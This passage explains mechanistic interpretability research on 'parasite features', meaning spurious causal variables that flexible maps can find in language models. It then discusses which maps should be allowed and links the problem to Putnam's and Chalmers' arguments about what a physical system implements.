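Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched for parasite features in real language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two of the coordinates. In the first task, the false algorithm makes the verb singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best intervention raised the log-odds of the verb form this algorithm predicts by 2.83, multiplying the odds by about 17. A rotation alone raised the log-odds by 2.03, a factor of about 8 in the odds. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map were about equally effective, at 2.46 and 2.53. For comparison, an intervention on the real relation between subject and verb number in Pythia-1B reached 4.3.

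Nobody would propose that a model works this way, so this parasite feature is harmless. The second task is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one from the last digits. If so, replacing the stored value in 27 + 64 (the base) with the one from 18 + 11 (the source), which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded.

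Two further tests suggest that this variable is a parasite feature. First, deleting the two dimensions that the map uses only lowered accuracy on ordinary additions from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random dimensions gave about the same accuracy. The model therefore hardly needs these two dimensions, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Second, the same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible algorithm for addition would do this, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry in this way.

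Testing on new words doesn't rule out parasite features either. In a third task, Llama classified the sentiment of short reviews. The researchers found a map through which the review's topic, food or entertainment, controlled the answer. On nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in the search for the map, the intervention made the target answer 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

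### Are unused directions a fault?

The added neuron suggests a rule against changing parts of the state that later layers ignore, but such a rule would exclude some correct maps. Suppose a layer stores p in two neurons, as (p, p), and the next layer reads only the first. The network's representation of p lies along the direction halfway between the neurons, so replacing p also changes the neuron that nothing reads. Sutter, Yao and colleagues recount that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues made a similar point when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described interventions of this kind as illusions.

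We can tell the two examples apart by replacing only the part that later layers read. In the network that stores (p, p), replacing the first neuron still changes p. In the gender example, replacing n alone changes nothing, because n is −0.5 for both subjects.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues object to parasite features because the two directions are causally unrelated, not because the network ignores one of them. They acknowledge that "causally unrelated" is hard to define inside a network, but they think either of two conditions is generally enough: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other steers the output. A feature that meets neither condition may still be a parasite. Parasite features can also have a high IIA, so IIA alone can't show whether a feature is one.

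### Which maps should be allowed?

Most researchers already restrict their maps, usually to linear ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, looks for each variable in a few perpendicular directions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps between activations and a simpler model, and requires that neither the map nor the map back lengthens any vector. This requirement limits the stretching that helps create parasite features, but still permits rotations.

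Another option is to require each of the algorithm's variables to have its own block of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement under matching interventions doesn't establish where the network represents a variable. A constructive abstraction specifies the location because it divides the network's own variables into separate blocks and computes each of the algorithm's variables from one block. The identity map in the equality experiment is of this type.

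Any restriction on the map risks excluding the form of representation the network really uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use nonlinear representations. In 2025, however, they knew of no nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Neuroscientists often use linear maps to compare brains with models, but some consider these maps too permissive and others unnecessarily restrictive.

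Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss what a network does, while unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm, and there is no agreed way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who used probes to read information from activations faced the same problem. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorize, or how its accuracy rose with its complexity, but never settled on one solution. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations.

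### Rocks, clocks and dials

The theorem resembles an older argument by Hilary Putnam, who argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton without inputs. Suppose an automaton runs through the states A, B, A, B while a rock passes through four different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we map r1 and r3 to A, and r2 and r4 to B, the rock reproduces the automaton's run. The argument depends on the rock never returning to exactly the same state, just as Lynch and Vaandrager's result depends on each state determining its own past.

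David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a map must also be correct for states the rock might have been in but wasn't. Putnam's map covers only a single run, so it fails this test. But Chalmers showed that even this requirement is too easy to meet. Suppose a system contains a clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Let the dial represent the automaton's starting state and the clock the number of steps taken. Together they determine the automaton's present state, so we can map every combination of the two correctly. The dial works like a history variable that records the input, and the clock works like a counter of completed layers.

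Chalmers therefore added the requirement that separate parts of the computation correspond to separate parts of the system. Whether this works depends on what counts as a part. In the proof by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, each variable has its own coordinate, and replacing that coordinate has the predicted effect, but every coordinate depends on the activations of the whole layer. Chalmers suggested that each part should occupy a distinct physical region, which in a network would mean a separate group of neurons. This would exclude the map in the proof, but also the correct map for the "p and q" network, which spreads each variable over both neurons. If we allow rotations to include that network, we also allow the map that makes gender appear to control the verb.
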